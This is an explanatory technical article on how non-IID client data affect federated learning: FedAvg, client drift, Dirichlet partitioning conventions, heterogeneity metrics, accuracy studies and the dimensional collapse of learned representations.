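# Non-IID data in federated learning: effects on learned features, transfer and out-of-distribution robustness

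## Federated averaging and data that differ between clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people and institutions that hold them. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a shared global model. Google introduced the method in 2016 for phones, whose photographs and typed text make good training data but are too private to collect. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists later applications: next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, medical models that several hospitals train together, and fraud detection across banks. The same paper describes Google's newest keyboard system, in which phones upload encrypted examples and protected server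 hardware does the training. Research on data that differ between clients mostly concerns the original arrangement, in which the clients do the training.

In *Non-IID data in Federated Learning*, a survey of 235 papers, Jimenez G., Solans and colleagues (2024) distinguish two settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are large numbers of small devices, such as phones, that are often unavailable. In cross-silo learning, they are a few organisations, such as hospitals, that each hold a lot of data. The clients' data usually differ in both settings, and the differences affect how well the global model performs and what it learns.

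### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed. Its aim is to find the weights $w$ (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that minimise

$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w).$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients, $n_k$ the number of examples on client $k$, $n$ the total, and $F_k(w)$ the average loss, or error score, on client $k$'s data. Every example counts equally, whichever client holds it. Oh, Kim and Yun (2021), in *FedBABU*, divide a round into four stages:

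1. The server picks some of the clients at random.
2. It sends them the current global weights $w_t$.
3. Each chosen client trains on its own data, often for several passes, and arrives at its own weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
4. The clients return their weights and the server averages them in proportion to the size of each dataset: $w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k$, where $n$ now counts only the examples of the clients taking part.

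Suppose client A has 300 photographs, client B has 100, and a single weight starts the round at 1.0. Local training moves it to 1.4 on A and to 0.2 on B. The server averages the two values in proportion to the number of photographs, so the new global value is 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.10. The server does the same for every weight in the network, and the next round starts from the result.

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each on a separate set of 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg meets this second condition because all clients start from the same weights in every round.

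Clients train for several steps locally to reduce communication. If each client takes only one step, using all its data, the weighted average is exactly one ordinary training step on the pooled data, but training then needs many rounds. On the digit images, with shuffled data, McMahan and colleagues needed 626 rounds of the one-step version to reach 99% accuracy, and 18 rounds when clients made twenty passes over their data in small batches. They then sorted the images by digit and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients held only two digits. With the sorted data, the same change in local training cut the number of rounds from 483 to 173, a much smaller reduction.

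### Three ways in which clients differ

The shuffled data were independent and identically distributed (IID). Each client's dataset was a random draw from one common distribution, so each client's loss was, on average, equal to the overall loss that training was meant to minimise. With non-IID data, a client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad survey of the field, describes sampling as drawing a client $i$ and then drawing an example from that client's distribution $P_i(x,y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ its label. The data are non-IID when $P_i$ differs between clients, which can happen in several ways.

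Under label skew, clients hold the classes in different proportions, so $P_i(y)$ varies with $i$. Phone keyboards are a standard example. Some groups of people use emoji that others never type, and a phone has no examples to train on for an emoji its owner never types.

Feature skew means that inputs of the same class look different from client to client, so $P_i(x\mid y)$ varies. For example, hospitals stain, store and digitise tissue slides differently and treat different populations, so two images of the same kind of tumour may look different (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022, in *FLamby*, a collection of medical datasets for federated learning). Differences between scanners and sensors are another source (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, in *FedBN*). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* instead uses "feature distribution skew" for differences in $P_i(x)$, such as the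 slant of people's handwriting, and lists changes in a class's appearance separately, although a difference in slant changes both $P_i(x)$ and $P_i(x\mid y)$.

Quantity skew means that clients hold different amounts of data. One of the *FLamby* datasets holds heart-disease records from four hospitals, with 303, 261, 46 and 130 examples. If FedAvg trained on all these records, it would weight the hospitals' models by about 0.41, 0.35, 0.06 and 0.18, so the third hospital would have little influence on the global model. In *FLamby*'s skin-lesion dataset, the largest client has 12,413 images and the smallest has 225.

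Real datasets probably mix all of these. The same input can also need different labels on different clients, as when people in two regions would finish the same phrase with different words. This is harder to handle, because a single global model cannot be right for everyone. Experiments mostly study label skew, because it is easy to produce from an ordinary benchmark. The common method, described in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026), draws each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution whose concentration parameter α sets how uneven the split is.

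Differences between clients can sometimes speed up training. McMahan and colleagues also trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client. The model reached the target accuracy in 41 rounds, compared with 192 when they divided the lines evenly and at random among clients. They suspected that long local training was especially valuable because a few roles had many lines. If so, quantity skew helped in this case.

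### Client drift

When differing data do cause trouble, the usual explanation is client drift. Over several local steps, each client moves towards the weights that suit its own data, and the average of those weights may not be best for all the data together. Take two clients with equal amounts of data and a model with a single weight $w$. Client A's loss is $3w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and client B's is $(w-4)^2$, which is lowest at 4. The average of the two losses is lowest at $w=1$, because A's loss rises more steeply. But if each client trains to its own minimum, the server averages 0 and 4 and gets 2, and another round gives 2 again. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, proved that drift can slow FedAvg even without random sampling, when every client takes part in every round and computes its training steps from all its data. Smaller local steps reduce the drift but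 also slow the training. Drift does not always prevent convergence. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) cites earlier proofs that FedAvg converges on non-IID data under certain assumptions.

### Looking inside the model

Drift describes how the weights move, but not what happens to the patterns that the network has learned to detect. To study those patterns, it helps to divide an image classifier into two parts. The backbone is every layer except the last, and it turns an image into a list of $d$ numbers, the representation $z$. The head is the final layer, a table of weights $W$ with one row per class. It computes the class scores $Wz$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. One of the small networks examined in *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) has a representation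 of 256 numbers. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, its head is then a table of 10 rows and 256 columns. The backbone computes the learned features, such as a response to fur or to a wing's edge, and the head only weights and sums them.

Researchers commonly measure learned features in two ways. The first is to count how many directions the representations use. Given $N$ test images with representations $z_i$ and mean $\bar z$, one computes the covariance matrix

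$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^{\top}$$

and its singular values, which give the amount of spread along each of $d$ perpendicular directions. Suppose the representations have two numbers each and three images land on (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). The singular values are 4/3 and 0: there are two numbers, but all the variation lies along one line. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Dimensional Collapse in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, use this spectrum to compare global models trained under different degrees of skew, and call it dimensional collapse when the representations occupy far fewer directions than the space offers.

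The spectrum measures how spread out the features are, which is not quite the same as how useful they are. A direction with a large singular value may encode only the colour of the background. A classifier also doesn't need 256 directions to tell ten classes apart, so a network could lose many of them and perform almost as well on its original task, but do worse on a new one.

The second measure is the linear probe, from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). A probe is a new linear classifier trained on a frozen network's representations of labelled images. Its accuracy shows how much class information a linear classifier can read from those representations. In a federated model, the useful comparison is between the probe and the model's own head, since both work from the same representation. If the probe is much more accurate, the representation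 contained class information that the head did not use.

A high probe score should be compared with a baseline, however. When Alain and Bengio probed a digit-reading network before any training, its random layers already reduced the error from 8% to 2%. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, cautions that a successful probe shows that information is present in the representation, not that the original model relies on it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* trains its probes on the full training set, which a real server would not have, so such probes can be used for diagnosis but not for repair.

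### Outcomes that are easy to confuse

Whether skew appears harmful depends on how accuracy is measured. Oh and colleagues trained FedAvg on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using 100 clients. Every client took part in every round and made one pass over its data each time. As the maximum number of classes per client was lowered from 100 to 10, the global model's accuracy on the clients' test images fell from 46.9% to 37.3%. When each client fine-tuned the model on its own data before testing, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77.5% over the same range. Oh and colleagues think the likely reason for the rise is that telling a few classes apart, with more examples of each, is an easier task. High accuracy on a client's own mix of classes is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned good features.

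Feature transfer is how useful the representation is for a different task or dataset. The usual test is to keep the backbone and train a new head on the new data, which is similar to a linear probe.

Accuracy on new clients is a separate question, because the task stays the same and the data change. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, measure it by holding out some clients entirely, along with some of the data from the remaining ones. The participation gap is the difference in expected performance between clients that took part in training and those that did not. In their setup all clients come from one population, so the training data resemble that population more closely as more clients join. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data, in the usual sense, come from a distribution that no training client had, and adding more clients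 of the same kind would not make the training data more like them. In small federations, the distinction between new clients and OOD data is less clear. *UniFed* (2021) uses tumour images from five hospitals with different stains, training on three hospitals and testing on the other two. Images from these two new clients are also OOD if their stains resemble none of those used in training.

An attacker can alter an image slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Adversarial transferability is how often a second model also misclassifies such altered images. A high rate is a security problem, but it does not directly indicate feature transfer, which is how well a model's features work on a new task.

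### Less learned, or less used?

A global model trained on clients with skewed data might fail to recognise cats because local training and averaging left the backbone without the features that distinguish them. Or the backbone might have those features, but the head might use them incorrectly because it is an average of heads from clients with few or no examples of cats. Shi and colleagues give evidence for a narrower representation, while *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* finds that class information survives but is partly unused.

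The two explanations predict different measurements. A probe should do much better than the model's own head if the features are present but unused, but only a little better if they are missing, in which case the spectrum may well also have fewer large singular values. Correcting a misaligned head might take only a small balanced set of labelled images (the *Mechanistic Evidence* experiments use 200), whereas missing features call for changes to how the backbone is trained.

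Skew between clients' data could harm both the features a model's backbone learns and the classification head. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) measured the two separately as skew increased. Representations of different classes became more alike, which makes the classes harder to separate, but representations within each class also drew closer together, which helps. The rows of the head became less aligned with the average representations of their classes. It is still unclear how much of the lost accuracy comes from the backbone and how much from the head.

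## Setting the degree of skew with a concentration parameter

To study how skew affects a model's backbone and head, researchers need clients whose data differ by a known amount. Few public datasets come divided among real clients, so most experiments artificially divide an ordinary dataset such as CIFAR-10. Of the papers that Jimenez G. and colleagues surveyed, 27% used the Dirichlet split, more than any other method. Another 20% used sharding, the sorted-block method that McMahan and colleagues applied to their digit images. The Dirichlet parameter α can take any positive value, so it allows finer control of skew than sharding, which offers only a few coarse degrees.

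### A Dirichlet split with ten classes

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. For $C$ classes, each draw is a list $q=(q_1,\dots,q_C)$, such as 70% cats, 20% dogs and 10% ships. The symmetric version treats all classes alike and has a single parameter α. Its density is

$$p(q)=\frac{\Gamma(C\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha)^C}\prod_{c=1}^{C}q_c^{\,\alpha-1},$$

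where the fraction in front only makes the total probability equal one. At α = 1 the exponent is zero, so all lists of shares are equally likely. Above 1, the density is highest where the shares are equal. Below 1, the exponent is negative and the density rises as a share approaches zero, so most draws give nearly everything to a few classes.

Suppose each client draws its own class proportions from this distribution and there are ten classes. Each share has a mean of 0.1 whatever α is, because the classes are interchangeable, and a variance of $0.09/(10\alpha+1)$. The mean of a squared share is its variance plus its squared mean, so over ten classes

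$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{c}q_c^2\Big]=10\left(\frac{0.09}{10\alpha+1}+0.01\right)=\frac{\alpha+1}{10\alpha+1}.$$

For a client with $k$ equally common classes, the sum of squared shares is exactly $1/k$. Its inverse therefore works as an effective number of classes. A client with 80% cats, 10% dogs and 10% ships holds three classes, but the sum is 0.66, which makes about 1.5 effective classes. Inverting the expected sum gives a typical value for each α:

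| α | Standard deviation of a share | Expected sum of squared shares | Effective classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.9 |

Raising α from 0.05 to 1 adds about four effective classes, almost as many as raising it from 1 to 100. When α is small, the effective number of classes varies widely from client to client.

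### Why equal α can mean unequal skew

Researchers use the Dirichlet distribution in two ways. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks*, Yurochkin et al. (2019) divided each class among $J$ clients. They drew the clients' shares of class $k$ from $p_k\sim\mathrm{Dir}_J(0.5)$ and gave client $j$ the fraction $p_{k,j}$ of that class's examples. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) instead drew class proportions for each client and gave every client 500 images.

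Dividing the data class by class also makes the clients' datasets unequal in size, because a client that draws small shares of most classes ends up with little data. *Federated Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) points out this effect for handwritten digits split among ten clients. With ten equally large classes and $J$ clients, the standard deviation of a client's size, relative to the mean, is $\sqrt{(J-1)/(10(J\alpha+1))}$. With 100 clients, this is 95% at α = 0.1 and 44% at α = 0.5. Such experiments therefore mix quantity skew with label skew. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by fixing the client size.

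With many clients, both conventions give a typical client nearly the same class mix, but with few clients the mix can differ a great deal. As α approaches zero, dividing the data class by class assigns each class entirely to one client, so two clients sharing ten classes get about five each. Drawing proportions client by client instead gives each client a single class, regardless of the number of clients.

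The notation causes a larger discrepancy. Hsu and colleagues write the distribution as $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the list of class proportions in the whole dataset and adds up to one. With ten equally common classes, the parameter for each class is α/10. Their α = 1 therefore corresponds to 0.1 in the table above and gives 1.8 effective classes, not 5.5. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) writes $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha\cdot\mathbf{1})$, which assigns the full α to each class. *FedGPS* (2025) uses $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$ with α = 0.1. If $p$ adds up to one there too, a client drawing from ten equally common classes has about 1.1 effective classes.

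A paper's citations are not a reliable guide to which convention it follows. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* cites Yurochkin and colleagues but draws class proportions separately for each client, while *FedAgain* (2026), on recognising kidney stones, cites Hsu and colleagues but divides each class among the clients. Verbal descriptions of the skew are no more reliable, since α = 0.5 is "severe" heterogeneity in the LoRA paper and "moderate" in *Fed-BAC* (2026). In *FEDDAG*, by Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026), the Dirichlet parameter sets how unequal the clients' dataset sizes are, and a separate percentage sets the label skew.

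The skew at a given α also depends on the number of classes, $C$. In general, the effective number of classes per client is $(C\alpha+1)/(\alpha+1)$. At α = 0.1, a client has about 1.8 effective classes out of 10, or 10 out of 100. All these ambiguities also affect studies that relate the rank of a representation to α.

Finally, software often adjusts the split after the draw. If many clients have drawn a large share of cats, the cats may run out before the last client gets any. *When to Trust Aggregated Gradients* (2023) fills the gap with examples of other classes, so the client's actual mix differs from the one it drew. Flower's *flwr datasets.partitioner.DirichletPartitioner*, which splits the data class by class, repeats the sampling if any client ends up with too few examples. It can also stop adding to a client whose dataset has passed the average size. According to its documentation,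 the original paper's code included this size limit, although the paper does not mention it. These adjustments matter most at low α, where the raw draws are most uneven.

### Measuring the finished split

Because α is ambiguous, it is safer to measure how different the clients' data actually are. One measure is the Hellinger distance, which compares the class proportions $q$ and $r$ of two clients:

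$$\mathrm{HD}(q,r)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\left(\sqrt{q_c}-\sqrt{r_c}\right)^2}.$$

The Hellinger distance between two clients' class proportions is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the clients have no class in common. If client A has 80% cats and 20% dogs and client B has the reverse, the distance is 0.45. The earth mover's distance is the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by the distance it moves, that turns one distribution into the other. If every pair of classes is one unit apart, it is 0.6 for A and B, because 60% of A's examples would have to change from cats to dogs.

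Entropy describes one client at a time. Lee, Park and Lee (2026), in *WHERE to Generate Matters*, use the normalised form

$$\tilde H=-\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_c q_c\log q_c,$$

which is 0 for a client with one class and 1 for a client with all classes in equal amounts. A and B both score 0.72 when cats and dogs are the only classes. Two clients that hold nothing but cats both score 0, the most skewed value possible, although their class proportions are identical. Entropy therefore measures imbalance within clients, and the Hellinger distance measures difference between them.

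An average over all clients can hide how unevenly the skew is spread among them. Lee and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among 20 clients at α = 0.1 and measured each client's skew as the squared distance between its class proportions and equal proportions, weighted by its dataset size. Five of the 20 clients accounted for 53.6% of the total.

The same score helps explain why low values of α cause the most trouble. Suppose that each class pulls the weights in its own direction, perpendicular to the others, with a strength that is the same for every class and client. Lee and colleagues show that the differences between the clients' training steps are then proportional to the squared differences between their class shares, though they accept that these assumptions do not hold closely in deep networks. In the ten-class example, the squared differences average $0.9/(10\alpha+1)$, which is about 0.001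 at α = 100, 0.08 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = 0.1. Client drift should therefore grow mainly once α is below 1.

### How accuracy responds

In the first systematic experiments, Hsu and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients for 10,000 rounds, using eight values of α. Accuracy changed most at low α, where nearly all of each client's images came from one class. With five clients per round and one local pass over the data, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35%, compared with 86.0% for training on the pooled images.

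Server momentum recovered much of that loss. With this technique, the server keeps a decaying sum of past updates and applies it in each round, and accuracy in the same setting stayed above 75%. A likely reason is that five single-class clients cover at most half of the ten classes, so each round pulls the model towards the classes present, and momentum brings in the updates from earlier rounds. With mild skew, learning rates spanning about two orders of magnitude worked well, but with strong skew and few clients per round the rate needed careful adjustment. A comparison that uses one learning rate throughout may therefore exaggerate the effect of skew.

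A more recent study sets the skew by Hellinger distance. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, used Dirichlet splits among 30 clients to reach five distances from 0 to 0.9, and trained for 40 rounds with ten local passes each. Their datasets were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), Physionet (features from heart recordings) and Covtype (types of forest cover). The table gives the mean accuracy of FedAvg over ten trials, in per cent:

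| Dataset | Pooled training | HD 0 | HD 0.25 | HD 0.5 | HD 0.75 | HD 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 58.9 | 43.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 88.2 | 80.4 |
| Physionet | 63.7 | 58.0 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| Covtype | 95.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 77.6 | 59.1 |

Jimenez and colleagues conclude that accuracy declines noticeably once the distance exceeds 0.5, and much more steeply above 0.75. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell 2.7 points as the distance rose from 0 to 0.5, another 4.6 points by 0.75, and another 15.6 points by 0.9. These thresholds are approximate because they tested only five levels. The thresholds also vary by dataset. On Covtype, accuracy had fallen 10 points by a distance of 0.5. They think skew is more damaging there because the classes in Covtype are unequal to begin with.

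These thresholds correspond to values of α. For two clients that draw their class proportions independently from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution over ten classes, the root-mean-square Hellinger distance is about 0.5 at α = 0.7, 0.75 at α = 0.2 and 0.9 at α = 0.03. The popular settings of α = 0.5 and α = 0.1 give distances of about 0.58 and 0.83, which fall on opposite sides of the steeper threshold at 0.75. A paper that tests only α = 0.5 could therefore easily disagree with one that tests only α = 0.1 about how harmful skew is.

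Skew also slowed training. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg needed 5 rounds to reach 90% of its own best accuracy at distance 0 and 15 rounds at distance 0.9. Under high skew, four alternative methods of combining updates or choosing clients improved on FedAvg by two points at most.

Jimenez and colleagues also tested two pretrained image networks on CIFAR-10, with clients updating only the last layers (the head). Under extreme skew, both did worse than the small network trained from scratch. The backbone could not have lost any features, since local training did not change it, so the damage must have come from the head.

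Lee and colleagues found a similarly steep decline with a larger network, ResNet-18. With 20 clients, half of them taking part in each round, FedAvg reached 67.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3, 55.5% at 0.1 and 39.2% at 0.05. SCAFFOLD, which corrects for client drift, raised accuracy to 75.3% at α = 0.3 but did not improve it at 0.05, where it reached 38.4%.

They then tested whether class imbalance itself was responsible by giving the clients at α = 0.1 a total of 13,437 artificial images. Spreading these evenly over all clients and classes raised accuracy from 55.5% to 64.4%. Adding the same number to each client's scarcest classes, with more for the most skewed clients, raised it to 71.7%. Both versions used the same generator, so the difference came from how the images were distributed. However, the generator was trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, which real clients could not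 share.

Some experiments find that increasing the skew has little effect. *The Impact of Federated Learning on Distributed Remote Sensing Archives* (Umashankar, Tomotaki-Dawoud and Schneider, 2026) reports work completed in 2021 with 2,100 aerial images, doubled by adding corrupted copies. The researchers gave each client a "monopoly" over a percentage of one label and spread the remaining data evenly. With four clients and common labels, monopolies of 0, 20 and 40% made no apparent difference. With eight clients and rarer labels, accuracy (measured by the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels) dropped only slightly as the monopoly rose from 40 to 80%.

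The design probably explains much of this. Most of the rarer labels occur in about 5% of the images, so even reserving 80% of the images of eight such labels for particular clients determines where only about a third of all images go. Each image also has several labels, so a client with few images of one rare label still has plenty with pavement and other common labels, which dominate a score averaged over images. The clients' data was far from the near-single-class condition in which accuracy collapsed on CIFAR-10. Umashankar and colleagues caution that a larger dataset might give different results.

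### What a label-only split leaves out

A Dirichlet split over labels controls how many images of each class a client gets, but every client's images of a given class are a random sample from the same collection. Apart from chance, $P_i(x\mid y)$ is therefore the same for all clients. Such a split cannot show what happens when hospitals use different scanners, or when one client photographs animals at night and another by day.

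The easiest way to add feature skew is to corrupt the images differently on each client. Jimenez and colleagues added random noise whose variance rose from client to client. On CIFAR-10, accuracy barely changed, from 66.1% without noise to 65.8% at a feature distance of 0.9. On Covtype, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 50.0%, but the accuracy of a model trained on the pooled noisy data also fell, from 95.6% to 68.5%. On Physionet, the pooled model did no better than the federated one at the highest noise level. Much of the apparent damage therefore came from the noise itself rather than from differences between clients.

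Researchers can also sort the data by their features instead of altering them. The Hist-Dirichlet method of Jimenez and colleagues averages the features of each example, groups the averages into bins and divides the bins among the clients with a Dirichlet distribution. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 again barely changed, from 66.4% without skew to 66.3% with the strongest skew. But the average of all the pixels in a photograph is little more than its overall brightness, so this result doesn't show how differences in style or equipment affect accuracy. For tabular health data, *On the Impact of Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning Environments* (2024) gives each client a different range of one feature. If that feature is related to the diagnosis, the split also creates label skew.

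Splitting by visual domain uses differences that already exist. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) assigns each client the retinal images of one clinic or hospital, so imaging devices, patients and clinical protocols vary together. This is more realistic than adding noise, but it has no α to adjust the size of the differences, and the effect of the device is hard to separate from that of the patients. Splitting by place or time raises a similar problem. When Jimenez and colleagues divided Snapshot Serengeti, a wildlife dataset, by location, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.7%, but the Hellinger distance between the clients' label distributions also rose from 0.01 to 0.53. The choice between natural and artificial clients also affects tests on clients that took no part in training.

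Researchers can use clustering to adjust feature skew without corrupting the data. A network first turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers like the representation $z$, and an algorithm groups examples whose embeddings are close together. Cars photographed by day and by night might then fall into different clusters despite having the same label. Arisdakessian, Wehbi and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Level Dirichlet Framework for Heterogeneous Federated Network*, combine this with Dirichlet sampling, both at the level of the clusters and within them. One client could then receive mostly night-time scenes and another mostly daytime ones, while the researcher still controls the degree of skew. Jimenez G. and colleagues had found no method in their survey that controlled two or three types of skew at once.

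Arisdakessian and colleagues report that their partitions are more realistic and test federated algorithms more thoroughly than ordinary label splits. But their realism must depend on the embedding. If the embedding network responds mainly to the kind of object, the clusters will largely reproduce the labels. If it does not capture a difference between scanners, no setting of the Dirichlet parameters can assign the scanners to different clients. The name can also mislead, because the "two-level Dirichlet" split in *Fed-BAC* divides labels first among servers and then among each server's clients, without using the features.

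Scott and Cahill (2024), in *Improved modelling of federated datasets using mixtures-of-Dirichlet-multinomials*, learn the distribution of real clients' data through federated computation instead of choosing α by hand. The server then divides a central dataset to match that distribution. The learned distribution improved simulations, but the method requires access to a working federation.

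## How skewed local training narrows the representation

Strong label skew greatly reduces a global model's accuracy. To test whether it also changes the model's features, Shi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 among 10 clients with α set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.25 and infinity (an even split). They trained MobileNetV2, a compact image network, on each split with FedAvg, then plotted the 100 largest singular values of the covariance matrix of each global model's representations. With the even split, almost all 100 values were above a small threshold. Fewer were above it at each lower α, so dimensional collapse worsened as the skew increased.

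The splits were less extreme than the values of α suggest. Shi and colleagues divided each of the 100 classes separately among only 10 clients, so a typical client still had about 11 effective classes at α = 0.01, 14 at 0.05 and 28 at 0.25.

The clients' own models showed the same pattern before averaging, with more singular values vanishing at lower α. Shi and colleagues concluded that the global model's collapse comes from the local models. They saw similar spectra with two other networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-32, and with CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The spectra were also similar when they replaced plain FedAvg with server momentum, FedProx (which penalises local weights for moving away from the global ones) or MOON (which encourages local and global models to produce similar representations).

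### From missing classes to unused directions

Shi and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified network that has no nonlinear steps between layers. The $L$ layers of the backbone then multiply into a single matrix, $\Pi=W_L\cdots W_1$, which maps an input $x$ to its representation $z=\Pi x$. Each singular value $\sigma_k$ of $\Pi$ is the factor by which the backbone scales the input along $v_k$, one of a set of perpendicular directions. If $\sigma_k$ is zero, inputs that differ only along $v_k$ get the same representation.

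Training changes these values through the model's errors. Each example pushes the class scores by $y_i-\gamma_i$, where $y_i$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma_i$ lists the predicted probabilities. Grouping the examples by class gives a matrix that summarises the learning signal:

$$G=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mu_c\,(e_c-\bar\gamma_c)\,\bar X_c^{\top}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is class $c$'s share of the client's data, $e_c$ is the label vector of the class, $\bar\gamma_c$ is the average prediction for its examples, and $\bar X_c$ is its average input. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each singular value changes at the rate

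$$\dot\sigma_k=NL\,\sigma_k^{\,2-2/L}\sqrt{\sigma_k^{\,2/L}+M}\;\,u_k^{\top}Gv_k,$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $M$ is a constant and $u_k$ is the direction in the class scores that the head pairs with $v_k$. The last factor, $u_k^{\top}Gv_k$, is the learning signal along direction $k$. The factors before it increase with $\sigma_k$, so directions that are already strong also respond more to the same signal.

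Suppose a client holds only cats and dogs, out of ten classes. Then $\mu_c$ is zero for the other eight, and only two terms remain:

$$G=\mu_{\text{cat}}(e_{\text{cat}}-\bar\gamma_{\text{cat}})\bar X_{\text{cat}}^{\top}+\mu_{\text{dog}}(e_{\text{dog}}-\bar\gamma_{\text{dog}})\bar X_{\text{dog}}^{\top}.$$

Each term is a column times a row, which has rank one, so $G$ has rank at most two. For any direction $v$ perpendicular to both the average cat and the average dog, $Gv=0$, so training does not push the backbone to respond more strongly along $v$. A client with all ten classes can have a $G$ of rank nine, which is the maximum because the entries of every error vector sum to zero. Rare classes have a similar effect to missing ones, because a class that makes up 1% of the data has one-fiftieth the weight in $G$ of a class that makes up half.

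The signal can narrow further during local training. Once the client's model gives almost no probability to the eight absent classes, its only remaining errors are mistaking cats for dogs and dogs for cats. The two error vectors then point in nearly opposite directions, and the rank of $G$ falls to about one.

The weights in turn limit how the representations can vary. If $\Sigma_X$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the covariance matrix of the representations is $\Pi\Sigma_X\Pi^{\top}$, so the representations can vary along at most as many directions as $\Pi$ has nonzero singular values. If only a few singular values have grown, nearly all the variation lies along a few directions.

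### Gaps in the derivation

The proof by Shi and colleagues applies to linear networks trained in infinitely small steps, whereas real image networks are nonlinear and trained in steps of finite size. It also assumes that the weights of neighbouring backbone layers start out balanced in a particular sense, and that the directions of the backbone and the head line up. The second assumption held approximately when they checked it on a three-layer linear network trained on handwritten digits.

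The formula for $G$ is an approximation because it multiplies the average prediction for a class by the average input, which is exact only if predictions and inputs are uncorrelated within the class. In practice, a model makes larger errors on unusual cats than on typical ones, and this can add directions to the signal. A low-rank $G$ also does not strictly limit how many singular values grow, because a weak signal can spread over many of the $v_k$ if the directions of $G$ do not match them.

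A larger gap is that the equation explains why few directions grow but not why existing ones vanish, since a direction without any signal keeps its strength. The global model that a client receives may already respond along many directions, and under this equation a client with two classes would leave most of them unchanged. The derivation therefore fits a client that trains from scratch better than one that starts from a model trained over many rounds. Weight decay, which Shi and colleagues used, could weaken the unused directions because it shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

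It also covers only one client. If client A's backbone responds only to horizontal differences and client B's only to vertical ones, their average responds to both, so averaging could in principle undo the collapse. Predicting which features averaging keeps requires a separate theory, and the evidence that the global model inherits the collapse comes from the measured spectra.

Work on unlabelled data supports part of that claim. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Representation in Federated Unsupervised Learning with Non-IID Data*, describe collapse in local and global models as entangled. But Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Separation and Distillation*, point out that spreading out the representations within each client does not guarantee a good spread after averaging. Two clients can each fill the same part of the space evenly and leave the rest empty. The paper's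 method assigns each client a few dimensions of its own to stretch, so that clients spread in different directions. It raised the effective number of directions in the representations and the accuracy of linear probes.

*Sharpness-aware Federated Graph Learning* (2025) applies the argument to graph neural networks, again after removing the nonlinear steps. Wang, Shen and colleagues argue in *Domain-Skewed Federated Learning with Feature Decoupling and Calibration* that feature skew also makes local representations collapse into a narrow subspace. This collapse would need a different explanation, because a client with equal numbers of all classes has no small $\mu_c$, however unusual its images are.

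### FedDecorr, a penalty on correlated features

If collapse begins in local training, the clients' loss function is the natural place to prevent it. Shi and colleagues' method, FedDecorr, is equivalent to penalising the variance of the singular values but takes less computation, because it avoids calculating them for every batch of images.

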